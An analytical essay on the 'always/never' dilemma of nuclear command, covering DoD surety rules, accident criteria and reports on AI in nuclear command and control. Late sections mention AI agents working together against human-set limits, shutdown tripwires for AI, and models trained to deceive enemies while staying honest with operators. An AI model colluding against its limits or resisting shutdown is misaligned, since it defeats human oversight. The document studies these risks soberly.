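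Another chapter, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, omits the phrase but gives the reason for "always" by explaining that a deterrent is only as effective as its command network. It also describes a conflict that arises in the command systems rather than the warheads. Modern systems must be able to run on internet-like networks so that leaders have reliable support that can survive an attack. The department concedes that this can make them more vulnerable, whereas the older systems had little exposure to hackers because they were cut off from the internet. A measure that serves "always" therefore creates a new problem for "never", as Feaver's theory predicts.

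### Instruction 3150.02

The rules that bind the armed forces are drier. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as Instruction 3150.02, took effect on 17 December 2024. It contains neither "always/never" nor any mention of AI. Its four standards all begin with the word "prevent":

- Prevent weapons in accidents, or weapons that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield.
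- Prevent deliberate arming, launching or releasing, except under emergency war orders or when a competent authority directs it.
- Prevent inadvertent arming, launching or releasing.
- Prevent unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to loss or unauthorised use.

In the glossary, the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance". The official version of "never" therefore means something like as rarely as possible.

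The department's standards cover only the never side, and its concern for the always side appears in the qualifications. Designers must add advanced safety and security technology to the maximum practical extent, but "consistent with operational feasibility". The definition of safety allows for limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. Surety includes avoiding any "degradation of weapon effectiveness". Staff may deviate from established procedures only in an emergency, which includes combat that demands extraordinary measures to employ nuclear weapons. The department evidently expected that readiness would sometimes override a safety procedure, although it does not describe this as a dilemma here.

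The Instruction keeps the older directive's requirement that decisions about safety, security or control take account of effects on the other two. This closely resembles Feaver's argument, but the glossary defines all three mainly as protection against accidents, theft and misuse, so conflicts between them would mostly fall within the never side. For instance, a guard post that makes theft harder might bring more armed people close to a warhead and create more chances of a mishap.

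The Instruction is more specific about disobedience. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for secret information on how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and deliberately detonate it. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to this information from the two-person teams that can reach a weapon. These people have already passed the screening for trustworthiness, but the department prefers not to rely on it. The Instruction has no comparable rule for crews who might refuse a valid order.

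In *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Department of Defense's press release on the new text, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the four standards hadn't changed in substance since 1960. The department revised the text because of digital technology, which it expected to make information processing and decision-making more reliable while possibly introducing new vulnerabilities. The press release doesn't mention AI, but this fairly describes the problem AI poses for nuclear command.

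### Public figures for "never" and secret ones for "always"

In 1968 Carl Walske, a physicist and Pentagon official, set out limits on the chance of accidental detonation of one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Engineers call these limits the Walske criteria. Under a related limit, if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point, as a bullet might, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

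These limits apply to each weapon, so the risk across an arsenal is higher. If 4,000 weapons each just meet the normal limit, the chance of at least one premature detonation over their lifetimes is about 4,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250,000. If the same arsenal suffers 100 serious accidents, each at the limit of one in a million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000. Accidents account for most of the risk in this example, and the criteria don't limit how many occur. A government could reduce the number by moving weapons less often and keeping fewer bombers on alert, but that would reduce readiness, so the dilemma remains even when every warhead meets the criteria.

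The limits also leave out much of what "never" means. An accident that scatters plutonium without a significant nuclear yield doesn't breach them. Unauthorised use by someone who sends the right signals doesn't either, because the limits apply only before those signals arrive.

There is no public figure for "always" that compares with these. The Department of Defense publishes a formula for a weapon's probability of arrival, which is the chance that it reaches the target area and detonates:

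probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike before launch, and probability to penetrate is the chance that it gets past enemy air defences. The department gives no values. With invented values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, the probability of arrival would be 0.68.

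This formula assumes that the order reaches the crews. According to Hayes, Strategic Command has the services separately estimate how likely crews are to receive and carry out a valid order, and uses the estimates to spot problems and trends but not to calculate weapon reliability. If that probability were 0.90 in the invented example, the overall chance would fall from 0.68 to 0.62. Hayes concludes that the overall probability of positive control is unknown, and worries that commanders who see only the incomplete figure will be too confident that a nuclear strike would go as planned.

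The government has withheld the test thresholds and results. One of the few public standards covers the radio link between the airborne launch control aircraft and the missile silos. Strategic Command grades a connection rate of 99 percent over 12 months as fully satisfactory and a rate below 96 percent as unacceptable. These are peacetime tests of a backup route, so they are weak evidence of whether an order would get through during an attack. Hayes also quotes General John Hyten, who told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months as head of Strategic Command. Hyten added that he couldn't effectively explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it along many different paths 50 years earlier.

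The difference between one in a billion and 99 percent does not show that the government cares more about "never". A link that fails one time in a hundred may be good enough when there are several others, but a single nuclear accident is a catastrophe. The secrecy also has an obvious motive, since publishing a weakness in the command system could help an enemy plan a first strike, while publishing a limit on accidents reassures the public. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the balance is right. They can check a proposed safeguard against a public standard for accidents, but they have to take the military's word for how much the safeguard would reduce readiness.

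### The Sandia film and *Command and Control*

Sandia's film *Always/Never* gave the phrase its longest official treatment. In its publicity, Sandia National Laboratories traces the title to policymakers after the Second World War, who wanted weapons that would always work but would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Stark (2015) gives the same account in *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons*, an article for Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Neither mentions Feaver, but they credit the policymakers only with the wish and don't claim that anyone used the words in the 1940s. The filmmakers could have learned the phrase from Sagan, whom they interviewed.

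The film runs for 143 minutes in three parts. The chapter list comes from Burr, who edited the film's release by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The first part deals with use control and ends with "The Always/Never Problem". The second deals with accidents. The third, "Ensuring Always", includes a chapter on whether the deterrent would survive an attack, so the film covers the always side of the dilemma and the reason for it.

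One of its stories shows how weak the "never" side of the dilemma once was. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior weapons scientist at Los Alamos, visited an airbase in West Germany with members of Congress. German fighter-bombers stood ready with American nuclear bombs, and the German pilots had virtual control of the bombs. Agnew asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. The arrangement was excellent for readiness, but the main barrier to unauthorised use was an armed sentry. Concern about such weapons led the Kennedy administration to order permissive action links for them.

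In the early 1970s the Sandia scientists Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy studied the risks in the stockpile and presented their findings using circuit boards burned in real nuclear weapons incidents. They warned that a fire could activate a weapon's thermal battery and arm it, and they worried most about bombers waiting on runways with weapons aboard. Stevens recalled that military officials thought there was already "enough safety", and the briefing took years to affect the weapons in service.

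Both stories keep the conflict between "always" and "never", but Burr argues that the film softens it. The film's narrator says that Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, found the briefing "sobering", but several of Schlosser's sources remembered his reaction as "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." The film includes LeMay's case for retaliating without Washington but leaves out his support for striking first. It also passes over launch on warning and the safety of land-based missiles.

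Blair appears briefly in the film. He told Burr that most of what he had said was cut, including his accounts of the missing Minuteman codes and of widespread predelegation. He also described a weakness that would have let two members of a Minuteman crew compose a complete and valid launch order that could have been sent to the whole strategic missile force. In his view, control of the most destructive American weapons has leaned "much more strongly toward always" for many decades. Not all of his claims are easy to check, but the omissions are documented. They all concern times when leaders or the military chose readiness over safety, so a viewer would learn that the two demands conflict but not how often readiness took priority.

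Schlosser's *Command and Control* is a useful corrective. It centers on the 1980 Titan II missile accident at Damascus, Arkansas, which the film omits. The book treats the dilemma mostly as an engineering problem. Schlosser explains that a mechanism that makes a bomb less likely to explode in an accident can also make it more likely to be a dud in wartime. The film ends with a tribute to the "proud legacy" of the safety effort, while Schlosser's subtitle refers to "the illusion of safety". Peurifoy was an important source for both, so their different conclusions don't come from access to different people. Readers who first meet the phrase in the book will probably remember the near misses better than the case for "always", but they will at least know that safety and reliability had competed.

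### Official statements on AI

Officials have been much less explicit about trade-offs when discussing AI. In a short passage of a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He also said that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the passage.

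The promise covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it, so it seems to extend to the analysis of warnings as well as the launch. A person already checks automated output at that stage, since the Department of Defense describes warning displays that staff confirm by voice with the sensor sites. But Cotton didn't say what the human in the loop should be able to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's conclusion would satisfy the wording, and so would one who can examine the raw data and disagree.

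Cotton also did not say whether the aims of acceleration and human control might conflict. Suppose that software cuts the analysis of an attack warning from three minutes to one. The president could use the two minutes saved to think, which is the kind of reform Feaver recommended. But planners could instead come to expect a decision two minutes earlier. The president would then gain no time, and the officer checking the software would have less. Requiring a human check also makes it less certain that weapons can always be used when ordered, because an enemy can kill the person or cut off contact. There are good reasons to accept that drawback, but Cotton presented the rule as if it had none.

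Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 is a statement of policy on the same subject. Hays quotes its position that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways this could happen, which are by affecting the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human actions.

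The provision on communications affects both demands, because an AI system could fail the never side by accepting a forged order or the always side by rejecting a genuine one. Stricter checks would normally reduce the first error and increase the second, and Congress gave no guidance on where to set the threshold. The requirement for positive human actions is easier to picture, since the stronglink already requires a person to enter the signal for intent. But the Walske criteria give designers of that switch a number to meet, while the policy sentence in Section 1638 uses only the words "should not" and sets no numerical standard.

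The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) records that senators raised AI again in written questions after Cotton's hearing. Jacky Rosen asked whether advances such as AI for weapons design would give greater certainty about warhead performance. Her question concerned the "always" side of the dilemma, and Cotton referred it to the weapons laboratories. At the hearing itself, Senator Angus King said that the whole point of military forces was that they should "never be used". He meant that deterrence should prevent war, which is a different "never" from the one in Feaver's dilemma. King's "never" hardly conflicts with "always", because weapons that always work are supposed to deter war.

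Applied to the official texts, the five questions give these answers.

| Text | Both demands? | Conflict between them? | Reason for "always"? | Who orders, who might disobey? | Continual adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Matters Handbook* | Yes | In some details | Yes | The president; misuse but not refusal | Partly |
| Instruction 3150.02 | Mostly "never" | Only implied by exceptions | No | The president; misuse but not refusal | Reviews of compliance |
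| Sandia film | Yes | Yes, but softened | Yes | Misuse, mainly | Yes, as history |
| Cotton's passage on AI | Yes, as speed and human control | No | No | The president; disobedience missing | No |
| Section 1638's policy sentence | Mostly "never" | No | No | The president; disobedience missing | No |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI statements, because one is only a paragraph long and the other a sentence. Cotton also discussed deterrence at length elsewhere in his testimony, so he knew why "always" matters. Still, both texts set rules for new technology in nuclear command, and a single clause would have been enough to acknowledge that a safeguard might reduce readiness.

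The phrase "always/never" doesn't appear in either of them, or in Rosen's question or Cotton's reply. Feaver's testimony uses the phrase but doesn't mention AI, and the 2024 Instruction contains neither. These are only a handful of documents, so an official may have connected the phrase with AI elsewhere. Hays, writing from outside government, does connect them, citing both the handbook and the Instruction for the "always/never rule" shortly before quoting Cotton, although only the handbook contains the phrase.

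## Reports on AI inside nuclear command systems

Writers on AI used the phrase "always/never" well before Hays did in January 2026. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, wrote that deterrence relies on an "always/never alert status" and repeated the expression in their conclusions. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a policy paper for the John Quincy Adams Society, referred to an "always/never" paradox. Neither gives a source for the phrase.

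Hays takes the word "rule" from the Pentagon's handbook. Of the three nouns, only Guerra's "paradox" suggests that the two demands conflict.

### What "never" covers

Avin and Amadae describe nuclear deterrence in terms from computer security. A security policy sets out who may do what, and the "trusted computing base" is everything in a system that enforces the policy. Under their policy for deterrence, authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch one. Guerra writes that forces must always be ready if needed but never "deployed in error". For Hays, "never" means no use without explicit presidential authorisation.

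Suppose warning software mistakes a satellite glitch for a missile attack, and the president believes the warning and orders a launch. This violates "never" under Guerra's definition but not under the other two, because the president is authorised and gave an explicit order. Now suppose a crew finds a way to launch on purpose without orders. The other two definitions rule this out, but Guerra's doesn't cover it because it isn't an error in the ordinary sense.

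The first case matters more here because writers on AI most often discuss the danger of a valid order based on false information. Read strictly, Feaver's "never" doesn't cover that danger either, since it concerns accidents and unauthorised use. The Nautilus Institute's version of negative control does, because it includes use by mistake. Guerra's version therefore leaves out an officer who disobeys orders but covers a president who acts on false information. That is a reasonable trade-off in a paper about AI, though she doesn't explain it.

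Avin and Amadae usefully include warning on the always side. Feaver's version begins with a proper order, which a leader can't give without learning of the attack. But Avin and Amadae's clause on detection doesn't rule out false alarms, so a warning system that sounded the alarm every hour would satisfy it.

### Other trade-offs in place of Feaver's

Avin and Amadae argue that AI makes both the "always" and the "never" demands harder to meet. Engineers protect a computer by shrinking its "attack surface", the points where an attacker can interact with it. They remove functions, restrict inputs or disconnect the machine from every network. Autonomous software undoes these protections because it needs many functions and inputs. Machine learning adds a further weakness, because an attacker can craft an input that reliably makes a trained model give the wrong answer. In 2019 nobody had a robust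 fix for this. Avin and Amadae therefore advise governments to keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command and the intelligence systems that support it.

That removes the need to choose between "always" and "never". Abstaining means giving up capability, some of which could have served "always", for instance if the forbidden software would have found a working radio path after an attack. Avin and Amadae recommend weighing pros and cons for conventional surveillance, but not for the nuclear core. They do see one way that doubts about "always" endanger everyone. A state that can't tell whether hackers have damaged its command system may become reckless through false confidence, or feel so vulnerable that it strikes first. Feaver cares about "always" for a similar reason.

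Within two sentences, Guerra moves from the paradox to a different problem, writing that meeting the challenge will require "balancing innovation with security". Those two goals do not correspond to "always" and "never". A new AI tool could make warning less reliable, and an old radio may be the surest way to deliver an order. Protecting a link against jamming is a security measure, but it serves "always" by helping real orders get through. A government could therefore balance innovation and security perfectly without easing Feaver's dilemma.

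The original conflict reappears in Guerra's discussion of interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs, because here a safeguard against error slows the response. Checking which data led a model to report a missile launch, and whether anyone has tampered with that data, takes time and computing power. If commanders skip the check, the system stays fast, but they have to act on an output they can't verify.

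Two of her recommendations have a similar drawback that she doesn't mention. She would separate early warning from the command system and have a person carry results from one to the other. This could stop a software error from spreading, but it adds a delay and another person whom an attack could kill. She also suggests that autonomous weapons should switch themselves off if they lose contact with their controllers. Like the Air Force's plan for turning back its bombers, this would let an enemy disable the force by jamming the radio. That risk is probably worth accepting for conventional drones operating near nuclear sites, which are the danger she has in mind.

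Her main proposal is a law, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced. It would deny federal money to autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over the choice of nuclear targets and over the time, place and manner of an attack. Guerra wants a statute partly because a Pentagon directive depends on whoever is in office. A statute is a stronger safeguard because later presidents can't easily change it, but Feaver's account implies that it would also be harder to correct if the right balance shifts with threats and technology.

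Hays introduces the two demands as compatible principles that leave "no margin for error", and does not use the phrase again in the AI chapter. But the demands do conflict in the history, where the command system of the late 1950s had to balance fail-safe mechanisms against "fail-deadly" ones that guaranteed retaliation even if the leadership was dead. They conflict again over permissive action links. According to Hays, their designers meant them to slow the process and leave time for human oversight, which may not suit AI tuned for speed.

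Hays gives the best example in a table of risks. AI could keep messages flowing in a war by rerouting them around damaged equipment, which serves the "always" side of the dilemma. But Hays warns that the new routes could bypass important decision-makers and produce a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. If the only surviving path runs from a regional headquarters to the missile crews, the software has in effect put that headquarters in command.

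Elsewhere Hays tells planners to reject "the false tradeoff between speed and survivability". This is good advice because, as Blair argued, a force that can survive an attack has less need to hurry. But speed and survivability both serve "always", so showing that a government can do without speed doesn't show that safety and readiness never conflict.

### False alarms

In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. A faulty chip caused another false warning in 1980. Hays notes that both incidents put nuclear forces on higher alert.

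Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains exactly the data that sensors would produce in an attack, so the only way to spot the mistake is to look outside the data. The argument is sound, but "almost certainly" depends on where the AI got its data. Software that received its data from the computer with the tape could not have detected the mistake, but software with its own connection to the radars would have received data showing that they were tracking nothing.

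The role of outside knowledge is easier to see with numbers. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *h* the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* the chance that it raises one if there isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real as *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In an invented example, *p* is one in a million on a quiet day and one in a thousand on a day of crisis.

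| Rule for raising an alarm | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Alarm is real, quiet day | Alarm is real, crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| Same system, stricter threshold | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 days | 8% | 99% |
| Two independent sensitive systems must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 million days | 99% | over 99.99% |

The same alarm from the sensitive system is almost certainly false on a quiet day and probably real in a crisis. An officer who reads the newspapers can tell a crisis from a quiet day, but software that receives only sensor data cannot. Knowing the context doesn't remove the danger, because about one alarm in eleven is still false in a crisis, when everyone is ready to believe it.

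A stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy but misses ten times as many real attacks, so the dilemma here is how to set the program's threshold. Requiring two independent systems to agree greatly reduces false alarms while missing only slightly more attacks. The Pentagon already looks for agreement between sensors that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. This agreement is useful only if the systems are independent. A training tape can imitate both sensors at once, and an AI that merges every source into a single assessment could similarly become a shared cause of error. Hays also worries that automation will speed up warning by bypassing the sensors needed to confirm it.

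As one remedy, Hays proposes building three separate AI systems. One would run every day, and two would stay isolated until a heightened alert, when officials would compare all three recommendations so that disagreements were not hidden in a single confident answer. This might work well for faults peculiar to one system, but all three would have to learn from much the same scarce evidence. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, point out that data exist on ballistic missile launches but hardly any on failures of early warning, so engineers would have to simulate them. Systems from three different companies could share the same gap in the simulations. The shortage of real data also means that nobody could measure *h* and *f* for a new warning system with much confidence.

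### Too much trust and too little

A person who checks the software is useful only if they are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine, especially under pressure. Guerra cites Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly forces during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Hays cites the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. These cases are decent evidence that trained crews can fail in this way, but both involved older automation and conventional weapons, so they don't show how often a nuclear warning officer would.

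Lin shows that a rule requiring a human in the loop guarantees little. Software in a command chain could do everything from processing the radar signals to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would still decide, so the chain would satisfy the rule. But the leader would have only the information the software supplied, and so no basis for rejecting its recommendation.

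The main concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) is that a leader weighing nuclear options may not know that AI was involved in preparing them. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise some reports, and the summary might then be included in an assessment that shapes nuclear options. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments. This modest proposal would catch indirect uses of AI that a ban on AI in nuclear command would miss.

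The opposite mistake, placing too little trust in the machine, gets less attention. Hruby and Miller call it a "trust gap". An officer can fail the always side of the dilemma by dismissing a correct warning or the never side by accepting a false one, and training could easily reduce one error by increasing the other. Operators who have watched an AI make fifty mistakes in exercises will question it more, including when it is right.

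Shanahan warns that preferring gut instinct to the machine could be "equally calamitous", but only in an endnote. The main text discusses only over-trust, and raises the possibility of outright prohibitions "to preclude any possibility that a nuclear weapon is launched in error". The Pentagon's own standard is only to minimise that possibility. If the chance of an erroneous launch had to be zero, almost any loss of readiness would be acceptable. Shanahan clearly doesn't believe that, since the essay also lists timely, assured and survivable command as a requirement.

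Writers also disagree somewhat about how close this future is. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The essay cites General Cotton's March 2025 testimony to support its call for human control, but uses an ellipsis in place of a sentence that Hays quotes in full, in which Cotton mentioned opportunities to move "toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This is some evidence of intent, but it doesn't prove Shanahan wrong, because Cotton could have meant maintenance software.

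### How AI could serve both demands

A safeguard that gives leaders more time helps both sides, and several of these writers think AI could provide one. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected well-designed automation to process information faster, pass on leaders' wishes efficiently, ensure that crews carried out orders faithfully and reduce accidents. By automation they mostly meant older systems that follow rules written by people, like an airliner's autopilot, and they considered the machine learning of 2019 too immature to run nuclear tasks without human control. Rule-based systems are dependable in situations their programmers foresaw and often poor in others. The paper's optimism is therefore partly about a different technology from the language models that alarm Shanahan.

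Communications are probably the strongest case for using AI in nuclear command. Hruby and Miller rated AI for reliable communications as relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising, though they wanted more research first. Hays explains that software might detect jamming or a cyberattack and restore a connection faster than any operator. A surviving link can carry an order to stand down as well as an order to launch, and a president who expects to stay in contact with the forces has less reason to decide early. The software could still route messages around the wrong people, but designers could limit that risk by fixing in advance which officials every route must include. That would leave fewer usable routes, so some of the always/never trade-off would remain.

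Hays also expects AI to help after an attack by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into a quick estimate of which forces have survived. This could weaken the case for launch on warning. Leaders fear waiting partly because nobody would know what was left, so a president who trusted the estimate might be willing to wait. But the estimate would depend on sensors that had survived the same attack. Any benefit would also depend on officials using the time they gained to deliberate, and Cotton's promise to accelerate decisions did not settle whether they would.

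Lin thinks AI could help control access to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously reviews everyone with nuclear duties for signs of unreliability, such as debts, drug use or security violations. Software could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to examine. It could also help confirm people's identities, for example by recognising their walk. A stricter setting would stop more impostors, but it would also stop more genuine officers whose walk had changed because of something like a sprained ankle. A guard can sort that out in minutes in peacetime, but it would be a serious fault during an attack.

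A similar problem affects one of Lin's criteria for judging whether a use of AI is risky, which is that a use is less risky if people can limit the damage when it fails. Lin illustrates this with an AI that launches missiles, though without recommending one. Such an AI would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile launched by mistake. But an enemy who stole the disabling code could also disarm the American response in flight. The safeguard would reduce the risk to "never" but create a risk to "always", which a list of only the ways AI can fail would leave out.

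More radically, Lin argues that the choice of weapons may matter more than the choice of software. Planners consider launch on warning because missiles in silos are vulnerable. A country without such missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm, however its computers worked. Lin doesn't say whether the United States should give them up. But doing so would make the country depend more on submarines, and the article's first example of a nuclear danger from AI is software that helps an enemy find submarines.

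Horowitz and colleagues caution that a disarming strike is difficult because the attacker has to track the targets in real time until the weapons arrive. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten submarines are at sea and a tracking system has a 90 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so at least one will probably survive. At 99 percent each, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90 percent. Submarines might therefore remain a good deterrent against very capable tracking, then become a poor one quite quickly as tracking improves further. A discovery that exposed every submarine in the same way would be worse still, since the ten chances would no longer be independent.

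### Giving the authority to a machine

The most extreme way to protect "always" is to let a machine retaliate. Guerra calls Perimeter (or Perimetr), Russia's semi-autonomous system for nuclear retaliation, a historical example of "pre-delegated authority". The description fits well because leaders set the conditions for a launch in advance.

A commander with delegated authority might exceed it, as LeMay said he would, or refuse to use it. A machine is assumed here to have no ambitions of its own, but it can't recognize when its conditions for acting have been met in a way nobody intended. Losing contact with the capital could mean a nuclear attack, a cyberattack or a broken cable. Guerra's autonomous weapons would respond to that silence by switching off, while a "dead hand" would treat it as a reason to fire. Each further condition designers added, such as evidence of nuclear explosions,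 would make a mistaken launch less likely but a failure to retaliate more likely.

Horowitz and colleagues predict that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky automation. They also mention that regimes that fear a coup might automate their nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people need to control them.

Feaver's theory of the 1990s offered no solution for a government that fears both its own generals and a sudden attack. Automation appears to offer one, because the response would no longer depend on the capital surviving or on the loyalty of officers. But the government would then have to trust the programmers, the maintenance staff and the few people with access, a smaller group that is harder to watch.

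All the writers who address automated launch oppose it, but for different reasons. Hruby and Miller consider it highly risky and want a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons "until the technology is better understood and proven", which leaves room to reconsider. Shanahan believes people must always make the decision because machines cannot replicate moral judgment or common sense. Lin expects wisdom, compassion and mercy to remain uniquely human for the foreseeable future, but is unsure about the long term. Progress in AI will weaken objections based on technical limits, but not objections based on who ought to make the decision.

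Lin also writes that no serious proposal has emerged to entrust a computer with the launch decision. This slightly overstates the case, since Guerra cites a 2024 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", and warns that such a system could become reality. Horowitz and colleagues raise the possibility that a state would threaten to automate its launches to gain leverage over an enemy, which later researchers examined in survey experiments.

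### The five questions and the disobedient machine

| Text | Source for the two demands | Both demands? | Conflict between them? | Reason for "always"? | Who orders, who might disobey? | Continual adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avin and Amadae | None | Yes | No | Yes | "Authorized personnel"; hackers and insiders | Yes, by testing and upgrades |
| Horowitz and colleagues, introduction | Wohlstetter and Sagan, on related points | Yes, as retaliation and safety | Yes | Yes | Leaders; military plotters | Partly, as fears change |
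| Hruby and Miller, summary | None | Partly | No | Only as "stability" | Human operators; disobedience missing | Yes, as technology matures |
| Guerra | None | Yes, with "never" as error | Yes, as speed against checking | Briefly | Human controllers; disobedience missing | Little, since law fixes the rule |
| Lin | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Yes | Only by implication | Yes | National leader; unreliable staff | Partly |
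| Shanahan | *Nuclear Matters Handbook* | Mostly "never" | In an endnote | Yes | Head of state; AI agents | Yes, by repeated studies |
| Hays | The handbook and Instruction 3150.02 | Yes | Yes, but not where the phrase appears | Yes | The president; officers and AI, but not refusal | Yes, by recertifying AI |

Whether a report uses the phrase "always/never" is a poor guide to whether it discusses the dilemma. Avin and Amadae use the phrase twice but describe no conflict between the two demands. Horowitz and colleagues explain in their introduction why a government might accept a greater risk of accidents to make sure it can retaliate, without using the phrase. They cite Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, which credits Feaver, so they may well have known the dilemma by its usual name. Shanahan and Hays both cite the same handbook, but only Hays took the phrase from it.

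In Feaver's account, the people who might disobey are soldiers, but the answers to the fourth question raise the possibility that AI might disobey. Shanahan warns in an endnote about AI agents that work together towards goals contrary to the limits people have set, and calls this misalignment. Hays expects that the command systems now being built may still be in use when AI exceeds human abilities, and recommends tripwires that halt an AI if it behaves dangerously, as well as physically isolated shutdown switches.

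Those switches would bring back the always/never dilemma. If warning or communications depended on the AI, a switch that shut the AI down by mistake during an attack, or because an enemy had learned how to trigger it, would leave the force without them. Hays doesn't discuss this, but one of Lin's criteria comes close to solving it. A use of AI is safer if the rest of the system can work competently without it. Officials could then shut the AI down at the first sign of trouble and lose only the advantage it had given them. This condition is easy to meet while the AI is new and the old equipment still works, but it gets harder as staff forget how to do the job by hand and the budget for the old equipment runs out.

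## Reports and commentary on advanced AI outside nuclear command

Nobody seems to have applied the phrase "always/never" to an AI system itself. Five web searches for the phrase and two for Feaver's writing on AI found no such use in reports, commentary or forum posts, but they didn't cover research archives or news databases, where somebody may have made the connection. Feaver would be an obvious person to make it, since he and Geers had already extended the phrase from nuclear weapons to cyber conflict. The searches found only one recent item of his, a Good Authority podcast episode about civil-military relations, and its description doesn't mention AI.

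Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, came closest to applying the dilemma to AI outside nuclear command. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he explained the "always/never dilemma" in full, including deterrence and the conflict between the two demands. He thought AI might make nuclear forces safer and more reliable if engineers used it well. But his example was about nuclear weapons, with AI only as a tool for controlling them.

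Rodriguez, the interviewer, mentions the phrase in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The summary still uses the word "dilemma", but the explanation in brackets gives only the two demands, so a reader can't tell why they form a dilemma.

Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, uses the phrase "always/never" and also has an AI programme. The laboratory's *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence* describes "always/never" as a set of principles that its engineers apply across a weapon system. *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*, in Sandia Lab News, reports that one message of a two-day summit on AI was "Not taking a risk is a risk." That is a fair point about delay, and the Department of Defense made a similar one in its AI strategy.

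### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

The department published the strategy in January 2026. Its central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. According to the paper, the strategy doesn't define the word, but a department lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values.

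The sentence is more candid than General Cotton's promise of both speed and human control, because it presents its two aims as a tradeoff. But speed of adoption is different from Feaver's "always", since a department that rushes an unreliable model into service still can't count on it. Misalignment also threatens both sides of the dilemma, because a model that pursues the wrong objective may both fail to carry out proper orders and do things nobody ordered.

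Like the policy sentence in Section 1638, this one sets no numerical limit, so one failure in a hundred missions and one in a million would both count as imperfect alignment.

The case for hurrying is reasonable. Withers and colleagues call the strategy's urgency appropriate and note that China's armed forces are looking to use language models in command and intelligence. A commentary from the same think tank (CNAS 2026) calls for faster adoption and continued human control, but explains that the two conflict because as people hand more tasks to machines, they can't supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them.

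### Deception on orders

Developers usually try to make AI models helpful, honest and harmless. Withers and colleagues point out that national security work can require the opposite of each, such as withholding information from someone without clearance, deceiving an enemy or using force. Withers and colleagues want models that can keep secrets, deceive and break rules when authorised, "without those behaviors bleeding into unauthorized ones".

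A model that runs a decoy computer network to trap hackers must lie convincingly to the hackers whenever its operators want it to, but it must never lie to the operators. This example has the structure of the always/never dilemma without the phrase.

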